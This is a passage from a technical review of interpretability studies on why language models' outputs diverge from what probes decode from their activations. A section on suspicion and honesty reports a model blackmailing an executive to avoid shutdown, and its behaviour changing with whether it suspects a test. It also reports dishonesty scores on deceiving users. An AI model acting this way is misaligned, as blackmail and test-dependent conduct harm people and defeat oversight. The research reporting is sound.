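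The attention update has 7.67 million parameters, about 200 times as many as the nine rows. Its 83.1% is an average over five training runs on mixed counting and addition tasks, and runs on this counting task alone reached 94.5 to 97.0%. Garcia takes this as evidence that the main fault is in how attention routes the count. But in a comparison with one run each, an update to the MLPs (the small neural networks in each layer) reached 96.0%, while the attention update reached 63.5%. Training almost any part of the model on counting seems to help. The training may teach the model to count better or just to reply with a number straight away, so these results don't show where the original fault is.

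Garcia also used a probe to read the count and added 100 to the logit of the digit the probe predicted, which gave 98.7% accuracy. He takes this as confirmation that the output head is the obstacle, but adding 100 to the logit would work equally well with a count from any other source, such as a person who had read the passage.

### A late layer that writes a fixed number

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes counting errors to a late layer. Venkatesh asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The wrong answers hardly depended on the list. For example, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every tested length from 8 to 15.

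In Llama 1B, probes at the last token recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards. Venkatesh then applied the logit lens before and after each step in the late layers, looking only at number tokens. In all three failing models, an MLP 85 to 93% of the way through the network changed the leading number to the wrong answer. He concludes that this MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

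As in the list-counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues, the probe may be detecting the length of the text rather than a count. Venkatesh trained each probe on 13 prompts that were identical except for the number of apples, from 3 to 15, so the length of the list determines both the count and the position of the last token. Venkatesh notes that the count can't be decoded from the embedding, but this does little to rule out text length, because the last token is the same in every prompt and receives information about the list only through attention.

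He also finds it significant that the count was clearer in lists of apples, which Llama 1B miscounts, than in lists of different words, which it counts correctly. Position would also explain this, since lists of apples differ only in length. Adding irrelevant text of varying length before the list would distinguish the two explanations.

The logit lens doesn't show the MLP overwriting a correct answer in Llama 1B either. Just before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 apples, and the MLP replaced that fixed number with another. In Llama 3B, the leading number was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so the MLP could have overwritten a correct answer only for the lists of ten.

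Removing the MLP's contribution is a more direct test. Venkatesh either set its output to zero or replaced it with its average over lists of ten different words. The table gives the models' answers.

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 1B, MLP output set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3B, MLP output set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
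| Llama 3B, MLP output replaced by average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In Llama 1B, removal corrected no answers and made the only right one wrong. In the last row, three of the six answers are exact and the others are off by one. So something that tracks the length of the list reaches the last layers of Llama 3B, and this MLP masks it. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also made Llama 3B answer 10, and the same MLP then pushed towards the correct number.

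This is reasonable evidence of overwriting in one model, although each condition used only one prompt wording. Researchers have also looked in late layers for the point where a user's stated opinion overrides a model's answer.

### Values that arrive late

To count, a model must compute the answer before reporting it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, removed that step by stating the answer in the prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1. The filler also repeats the wrong word 12 times. Karim and colleagues call a wrong answer a procedural hallucination, because the model has the facts it needs and only has to copy a word.

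With 256 filler tokens in each stretch, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20.0% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it gave another word from a set of about 50 candidates, usually because it was biased towards recent words. The table shows how often a linear probe at the position from which the model produces its answer recovered the right word when the model had given a wrong candidate.

| Filler tokens | Model right, all prompts | Probe, embedding | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer |
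|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |

At the shorter distance, the right word had reached the right position in most of these errors, but only in the second half of the network, which left few layers to turn it into an answer. At the longer distance, the word reached that position less often. Some errors on this task therefore occur because the word does not reach the right position, and others because the model fails to use it once it is there.

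The probe's lead over chance is smaller than it looks. Karim and colleagues put chance at 2% because there are about 50 candidates. But a prompt normally contains only two of them, so a probe that only detected which words had appeared could be right half the time by guessing between them. Of the 73.9% and 39.0% results, only the first exceeds that 50% baseline. In a harder version, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, the probe recovered the right word in 35.4% of errors at 256 tokens, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the three values.

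To find the layers responsible, Karim and colleagues patched activations from runs with harmless filler into runs with misleading filler. They report that late attention layers restore the right word and late MLPs corrupt it. The evidence on attention is consistent with this, since patching the attention output at layer 33 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B recovered 18% of the lost margin between the right word and its competitor.

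The evidence suggests that the last MLP was not causing the errors. If it had been, replacing its output with the output from a better run should have helped, but this patch reduced the margin further, by an amount equal to 20% of the original loss. The MLP may instead dampen whichever word is ahead, which would make its output from the better run count against the right word.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 filler tokens, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, so distance is the main obstacle in this task. But restating the value gives the model the information again, so this result doesn't show whether the model could have used the copy it already had.

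### Probe and output head on the same state

Many of these probes read a different layer or position from the one the output head reads. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) avoid this problem in *RepProbe*. They asked video language models, which take video as well as text, how many times an action repeats in a clip. Their probe read the state after the last layer at the last token of the prompt, which is the same state the output head uses to produce the first token of the answer.

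They cut clips with 1 to 20 repetitions from exercise videos and also generated artificial clips, such as a disc flashing a set number of times. They trained the probe on 1,000 labelled clips. No exercise video supplied clips for both training and testing. The table gives the average error in repetitions and the share of predictions within one of the true count, on sets with equal numbers of clips for each count.

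| Model and clips | Error, answer | Error, probe | Within one, answer | Within one, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise | 3.91 | 2.49 | 37.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise | 7.88 | 3.05 | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, artificial | 7.75 | 0.62 | 16.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, artificial | 7.77 | 0.59 | 17.5% | 92.5% |

Always answering 10 would give an average error of 5.0 on these sets, so Qwen's answers on the exercise clips were worse than a constant guess. More than half of its gap to the probe would disappear if it stopped giving numbers far too low or too high. Cosmos is a fairer comparison because its answers did carry information about the count, and the probe still reduced the error by 1.42 repetitions. Almost all of that improvement came from clips with few or many repetitions. For 7 to 13 repetitions, Cosmos's answers and the probe were about equally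 accurate.

The gap is largest on the artificial clips, but the evidence from them is weaker. The models received only 16 frames of each four-second clip, which is too few to show 20 cycles. A disc that flashes 16 times could look the same in every frame. Yet the probe was within one of the true count on over 90% of the clips with 14 to 20 cycles. It probably relied on patterns that arise when regular motion is sampled at regular intervals. Such patterns would identify the count in clips from the same generator even if the model had not tracked the repetitions.

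Several checks support the probe's results on the exercise clips. A Cosmos probe trained on shuffled labels had an average error of 6.57. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but after Khoshnoodi and Bargal controlled for duration, the probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. But the language model itself may have contributed little to the count, because the error of a Cosmos probe was already 2.91 after the model's first layer and fell only to 2.49 after the last.

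Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the failure is in the output, where the answers cluster on certain numbers, with ten alone making up 13.7% of them. They also compared the logits of the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. Whatever the clip showed, the word with the highest logit was usually "fifteen" for Qwen and "eighteen" for Cosmos.

A constant preference for one number could be a threshold failure rather than an unread direction. If the logit for "fifteen" is too high on every clip, subtracting each word's average logit would remove the preference and might reveal the count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal don't report this test, so their results show that the count is lost at the output but not which of the two causes is responsible. Two-digit answers are harder to interpret because the model writes "14" as "1" followed by "4", and the second digit comes from a later hidden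 state that the probe didn't read.

### Separate directions for knowledge and prediction

Multiple-choice questions avoid two-digit answers, and they let researchers compare the correct option with the option the model will choose at the same token. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the last token of each question. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. The researchers call the difference between the two the knowledge-prediction gap.

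The gap depended heavily on the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge probe was more accurate than the model by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA and by 29.3 points on the age questions in BBQ. BBQ tests for social bias, and many of its questions don't contain enough information to answer them. On tests of factual knowledge, the gap was only 0.2 points for science and engineering questions and 0.0 for medical research questions.

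This pattern suggests that the probe learned something other than facts. On BBQ, the model chose "undetermined" in 13 to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38 to 51%. A probe trained on thousands of labelled BBQ questions can learn that this option is often marked correct. A probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA examples may likewise learn a convention specific to that test. The activations must still encode which option fits the convention, but calling that information "knowledge" overstates it.

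Park and colleagues also measured the angle between the two probes' sets of directions, which is 0° if the sets coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. In the late layers where they went on to intervene, the angle was close to 90°, about the same as the 88.7° between random sets. Across eight tests, Llama's angle tended to be larger when its gap was larger (rank correlation 0.976). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.619, which could be due to chance.

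Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If the model gets nearly every question on a test right, the probes for the correct option and the chosen option train on almost the same labels and should find similar directions. If it makes many errors, the labels differ more, and the directions can too. The angle between the directions would therefore tend to increase with the gap, whatever caused the errors.

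They also found that the prediction directions were 65° to 70° away from the output head's rows for the answer symbols. These directions carry the choice the model goes on to make, so later layers must translate it. This bears on Garcia's argument, because a large angle to the output head in an earlier layer is not evidence that the information cannot affect the output.

### Writing the probe's verdict into the model

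The correction that Park and colleagues propose, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe gives the same scores as the knowledge probe. For a hidden state *h*, the two probes compute a score for each option:

z_know = W_knowᵀ h + b_know

z_pred = W_predᵀ h + b_pred

KAPPA then replaces *h* with

h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (z_know − z_pred)

Each *W* has one column of weights per option, and each *b* contains the constants. The last bracket is the change needed in the prediction scores. Multiplying it by the factor before it gives the smallest change to *h* that produces exactly that change in scores. The component of *h* perpendicular to the prediction directions does not change.

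Suppose there are two options, A and B, and each probe gives one score, positive for A and negative for B. Let *h* be (2, −1), where the prediction probe reads the first number and the knowledge probe reads the second. The model is about to choose A, but the knowledge probe favours B. To match the knowledge score, the prediction score must change by −1 − 2 = −3, so *h*′ is (−1, −1) and the model now leans towards B.

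In practice, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by a factor α, which they set to 30 when they changed one layer and 10 when they changed several. With α = 30, the state in the example becomes (−30, −1). This is no longer a minimal realignment, because it writes the probe's prediction into the model at 30 times its original strength.

The table gives accuracy with KAPPA applied at six layers. The models had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning, even on the maths problems.

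| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With KAPPA | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | With KAPPA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| BBH (algorithmic) | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ (age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |

For Llama, KAPPA closes most of the gap on three of the four tests. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, it closes only a quarter of the gap, so the prediction directions must control Qwen's answer less than the probe's accuracy suggests. The gap also remains in larger models. On TruthfulQA, the probe was 9.6 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B, and KAPPA with α = 80 raised that model's accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%.

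A preference for one option position can't explain these gains, because Park and colleagues chose prompts on which the models used all the options about equally, and they tested each question with its options in several orders. But a cruder method sometimes did as well. On TruthfulQA, adding one fixed vector to every question raised Mistral 7B's score from 40.7% to 52.8%, compared with 51.0% for single-layer KAPPA at its usual strength. A fixed vector adds no information about individual questions, so the 12-point gain must come from a change in how the model weighs the information it already has.

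KAPPA can't do better than its probe except by chance, and a poor probe makes the model worse. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B scored 63.5% on its own and the knowledge probe scored 56.6%. Single-layer KAPPA lowered the model's score to 53.0%, even though the model's agreement with the probe rose. The directions also transfer poorly. Probes trained on one test often didn't help on another or did harm. There were exceptions between similar tests, such as TruthfulQA to BBQ, where agreement rose by 5.7 points. If one general direction encoded the model's knowledge, the correction should have transferred more widely.

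The correction's success shows that the prediction directions influence the answer, but not that the model stores its knowledge in the directions the knowledge probe found. The same formula could insert the output of a classifier that never used the model's activations.

Park and colleagues also tried single-layer KAPPA on Qwen 2.5 7B without answer options, using probes trained on the multiple-choice versions of the benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The same model had scored only 47.8% on GSM8K when it had to pick an option immediately. Letting it write out an answer helped far more than any change to its hidden states, presumably because it could work through the problem first.

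## Is decodable information used by the model at all?

A shifted threshold or an unread direction can keep an answer the model has computed from reaching its output. But a probe can also decode information that no later step of the computation depends on. In that case, the failure can't be explained by a faulty connection between the information and the answer, because the two were never connected.

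### Why a model carries information it does not use

Some decodable information is left over from the input. Traces of the original words can persist in the residual stream, and a probe can pick up any label those words predict. Other information is a by-product of other computation. For instance, a model has to track each token's position, which can make the length of a list decodable even if the model never uses it as a count.

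A model can also encode information for a different prediction from the one a researcher is studying, because training rewards it for predicting every token of a text. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). At the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves many facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before it has seen which of them will be relevant. "Chicago" may then stay decodable in a sentence about his sport without affecting how the sentence ends.

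The directions that probes find often matter for some prediction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. They calculated how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes along each probe's directions, and compared this with a control probe trained on random labels. From training step 64 onwards, the error was more sensitive to the real probes' directions in about 90% of measurements on the 1-billion-parameter model. For part of speech, the sensitivity later fell, although the property remained easy to decode. A prediction can also be sensitive to a direction for reasons unrelated to the property the probe decodes from it.

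### Removing information and adding it

Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which deletes a property from a model's activations and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In BERT, probe accuracy for a property correlated poorly with how much the model's word predictions depended on that property.

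Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found the attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted those outputs in the "true" direction while the model wrote, a method they called inference-time intervention. This raised the share of truthful answers that Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%, so shifting activations in these directions can change answers. But the shift was the same for every question, so it may have changed the model's general tendencies more than its use of particular facts.

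A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information, because later layers reconstruct it, or because those layers read it along a different direction from the probe's. An added vector may be too weak or applied at the wrong layer or token. Several of these explanations remain possible for the failed steering in clinical triage and the weak activation edits in the grid study. As a positive control, researchers can test the same edit on a behaviour that clearly depends on the information. If that behaviour doesn't change either, the edit was probably at fault.

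### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets so that they would know in advance which information the task requires. The basic version had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. In the sequence ([{}]), the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs only the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The models had two layers, with one attention head per layer. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more tokens back.

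A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. Depth predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true values. Distance, meaning how far apart two tokens are in the tree formed by the nesting, was barely decodable. The correlation was only 0.35, and the probe's squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average.

Sharma and colleagues then removed each kind of information. They tested distance on the basic version and the other kinds on versions with more bracket types or deeper nesting.

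| Removed part | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Depth direction | 0.0 |
| Distance directions, 2 dimensions | 0.0 |
| Random directions, 2 dimensions | 19.7 |
| Distance directions, 8 dimensions | 1.5 |
| Random directions, 8 dimensions | 48.5 |
| Attention to the matching bracket | 96.7 |
| Attention to a random token | 1.4 |

The models clearly rely on attention to the matching bracket. Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't use depth or distance is too strong, because the accuracy score covers only the choice of closing bracket, for which depth is irrelevant. The models may use depth for two other predictions where it does matter: whether a bracket must close now, as it always must at the deepest level, and whether the sequence can end.

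The models may also use depth and distance to find the matching bracket. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with their keys. When the researchers removed eight dimensions associated with the probes from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78, from nearly 1. They report no comparison with random directions for this test. But the probes in the main experiment read the output of the last layer. If the researchers removed the directions there too, the removal could affect only the output head, and the experiment would have missed any use of the information in earlier layers.

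A follow-up on subject-verb agreement shows how redundant routes can hide a model's use of information. In three of four models, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model also carried the subject's number through its first layer, so accuracy fell severely only when both routes were blocked.

### Counting shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a vision transformer's activations and what the model uses. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained one to count one to ten black shapes, and it was always right on new images. The model gives its answer from an additional token, called CLS, that gathers information from the patches.

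One experiment used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy with only the square. Patching the square's activation from a middle layer of the first run into the same place in the second changed the model's predicted count from 1 to 2, even though both images contained the same square. The reverse patch changed the count from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes on such tokens predicted the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the tokens had no effect.

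Similarly, probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention explains both results. By the final layers, attention no longer moves the count from the shapes' tokens to the CLS token, so what the shapes' tokens contain can't affect the answer. In the middle layers, attention is still bringing information into the CLS token and can overwrite whatever an experimenter puts there. The failed middle-layer patch shows that the model can recover the count from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model would never have used the copy in the CLS token.

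The middle-layer result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. When the original image had four shapes, patching the rectangle's token into a run on an image with only the rectangle raised the model's predicted count from 1 to 2, never to 4. The token may encode something less specific than the count, such as whether other shapes are present. A probe trained to predict the exact count would do poorly on this token even if it could read that information perfectly.

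### Gains on paper and settled gains

People tend to take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether this distinction affects risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B in *Representation Without Control*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open, then computed a direction by subtracting the average layer-18 activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The settled prompt scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that also asked the model to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

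Steering along the direction had a median effect of zero on both the wager and the risk level at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the researchers added the direction or subtracted it. Differences in the signal within a pair had almost no correlation with differences in the wager (0.07) or the risk level (0.00).

This looks like a signal the model doesn't use, but the positive control nearly failed too. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as realized or on paper. Adding the direction raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. If the edit barely changes the model's answer to a direct question about the property, its failure to change wagers doesn't show that wagers are independent of the property. The control used a slightly different vector, and some prompts repeated the instructions.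 Walsh and Barkett also steered only the last token at one layer.

The control also showed a gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs. Across the runs with and without steering, the model labelled 86% of the open outcomes correctly but only 17% of the settled ones. Such a strong preference for one label could be another threshold problem.

### The Jacobian lens

These studies each test a few variables, whereas Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a general division between information a model can report and reason with and information it uses only for routine processing. They ran their experiments at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare this division to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when a limited channel makes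 it available across the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Their method finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final state changes when an entry of the earlier activation changes slightly. E averages it over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the matrix to an activation:

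lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the output head, and norm is the usual rescaling before it. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Suppose an activation has two entries, later layers add the first entry to the second, and the output head's score for "spider" equals the second entry. For the activation (5, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian includes the effect of the later layers, turning (5, 0) into (5, 5), so the J-lens gives a score of 5 (before rescaling). Averaging the Jacobian over many texts keeps an activation's general effects and discards those specific to one prompt.

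Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors could combine to form almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to weighted sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, with no negative weights and *k* usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum, and the rest lies outside the J-space. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The J-lens gives coherent words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, after which it mostly shows the next token.

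### A small component with most of the effect

To answer how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens at the middle layers, and replacing its vector with the one for "ant" changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for such intermediate steps from average activations, without the J-lens. Only 10 to 15% of a probe's variance lay in the J-space. When they replaced that component with another concept's, the model gave the answer matching the new concept in 61% of 90 questions. Replacing the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space from changing. Most of what the probe captured therefore had little effect of its own, although the model was using the concept it identified. Steering along a probe's direction could have little effect even when the model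 depends on the information.

Verbal reports followed the same pattern. The model had to think of an item in a category and then name it. Swapping the J-space component of a concept put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. This result is less surprising, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words.

### Suppressing the J-space

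In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, to avoid blocking the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, and its predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less than on the two-step questions. Its performance on maths problems also dropped less when it could write out its steps.

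Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The division between reasoning and routine tasks is also less clear than the summary suggests, since performance also fell on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall of single facts. Most of the tasks on which performance held up require choosing among options or copying from a passage, while most of those on which it fell require producing new words. Removing directions that stand for words might lower performance on the second group for that reason alone.

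In another intervention, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content from one token to later ones. This left most text prediction intact, changing the most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. But the model became much worse at identifying a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations. Its success rate fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no such drop.

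### Used for writing, unavailable for report

A model can use the same information through the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language, then swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French. After the swap, the model said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, answers to direct questions matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial, while the swap hardly affected how the model continued the text or detected inserted sentences.

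"Spanish" was present in the J-space during all four tasks, so the edit had something to change in each one. The Spanish text also stayed in the prompt, so the model could imitate it without needing the name of the language.

A second experiment used the number of characters in a line. When the model continued a passage with line breaks, it broke lines at about the right width, yet no number words appeared in the J-lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but left the line breaks unchanged. The unchanged line breaks are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use these numbers to place breaks, because the J-space contained no numbers during that task and the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The better evidence is that the model placed the breaks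 correctly without them. Results were similar across 11 passages.

### How this could produce an encoding-output gap

A linear probe can read the whole activation, but on this account, reports and flexible reasoning depend on the J-space, a component that accounts for less than a tenth of the activation's variation. A probe could therefore detect a line's length, or perhaps a hazard, and that information could affect some routine prediction, but the model would be unable to mention it or reason from it unless it also entered the J-space.

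Gurnee and colleagues did not test this on questions that a model gets wrong and a probe gets right. In their line-length experiment, asking for the count was enough to bring it into the J-space, and the model nearly always answered correctly. They don't know what determines which information enters, so their account doesn't yet explain why a question about a patient's message would fail to bring a hazard into the J-space. One test would be to compare the J-space contents for hazards the model mentions and hazards it misses. The account also can't explain most of Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task, where the verdict had already reached the logits.

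The J-space may help explain counting errors, but the evidence on numbers is mixed. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in questions about their properties. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong, and number words had the lowest success rate. Claude may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or inside it along directions that the lens doesn't capture. The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token, so a word's absence from the lens's output doesn't prove that the model can't report the concept.

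Claude can also leave information in the J-space unstated. When the researchers started Claude's answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. In 88% of cases, Claude still argued for that option.

### Suspicion and honesty

Suspicion of being tested is one case where the J-space affects behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens while the model is still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

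The model had usually stated its suspicion, so the information was mostly not hidden. Nanda points out in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that the text it writes affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because the model never attempted blackmail without the edit, even in responses that mentioned no test.

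The researchers also changed what enters the J-space with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles relevant to the task. They trained it only on the words of the reflection, not on its behaviour in the tasks. The trained model behaved more honestly even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-lens. The table gives average dishonesty scores, from 0 to 1, before and after the researchers removed the vectors for such words.

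| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following secret orders to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors eliminated nearly all of the improvement. On the second, removing them also made the original model worse, and the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of that advantage did not depend on the vectors. Nanda likes the method but considers it weak evidence for the workspace account, since other theories could also have suggested the method.

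### Commentaries and replication

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, in the same set of commentaries, are more cautious about the comparison with the brain. The theory's workspace connects separate specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't show that Claude has such modules.

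In *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the paper drops most of the requirements for a workspace that don't come naturally with reportability. He also notes that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which the paper acknowledges. His first objection applies to the naming experiments but is less convincing for the spider question, where the swapped word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the second, *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on a similar spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" ranked first in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The comparison covers only one prompt, and the author did not intervene on the model.

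Nanda believes that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. He expects many false positives, and would use the lens more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them. He and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on verbal reports, and the multilingual experiments worked. The experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, which he thinks could be due to their own mistakes or a less capable model.

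On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. His replication therefore doesn't confirm that Qwen reasons through the intermediate step.

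## Does training teach models to say something other than what they represent?

Training scores a model's outputs. In pretraining, the score is the probability the model gave the next token of a text. In post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, a person, a program or another model usually grades a whole reply. Neither score depends on what a probe could read from the activations, so nothing in training directly requires an answer to match the model's internal estimate.

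Rewarding only correct answers indirectly requires a model to use an accurate estimate if it has one, because doing so improves its score. Training should push answers away from the estimate only where another answer scores higher. This could happen because the model learns to imitate human text, including its errors, because graders give credit for a guess but not for "I don't know", or because human raters prefer replies that agree with the user.

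### Imitating human text

A base model learns to continue a text as its author would have, even when the author is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models can reproduce errors from their training text. A model could in principle represent a claim as false and still give it a high probability because the surrounding text makes it likely.

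Most of their analysis concerns a different source of error. They prove that even a base model trained on error-free text must make mistakes if its probabilities track its training data well. Apart from some small terms, its error rate is at least twice the rate at which its probabilities fail to separate valid statements from random errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because that share estimates how many facts the text leaves out. When a model gets one of these missing birthdays wrong, it has no representation of the correct date, so a good probe would fail too.

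### Points for guessing

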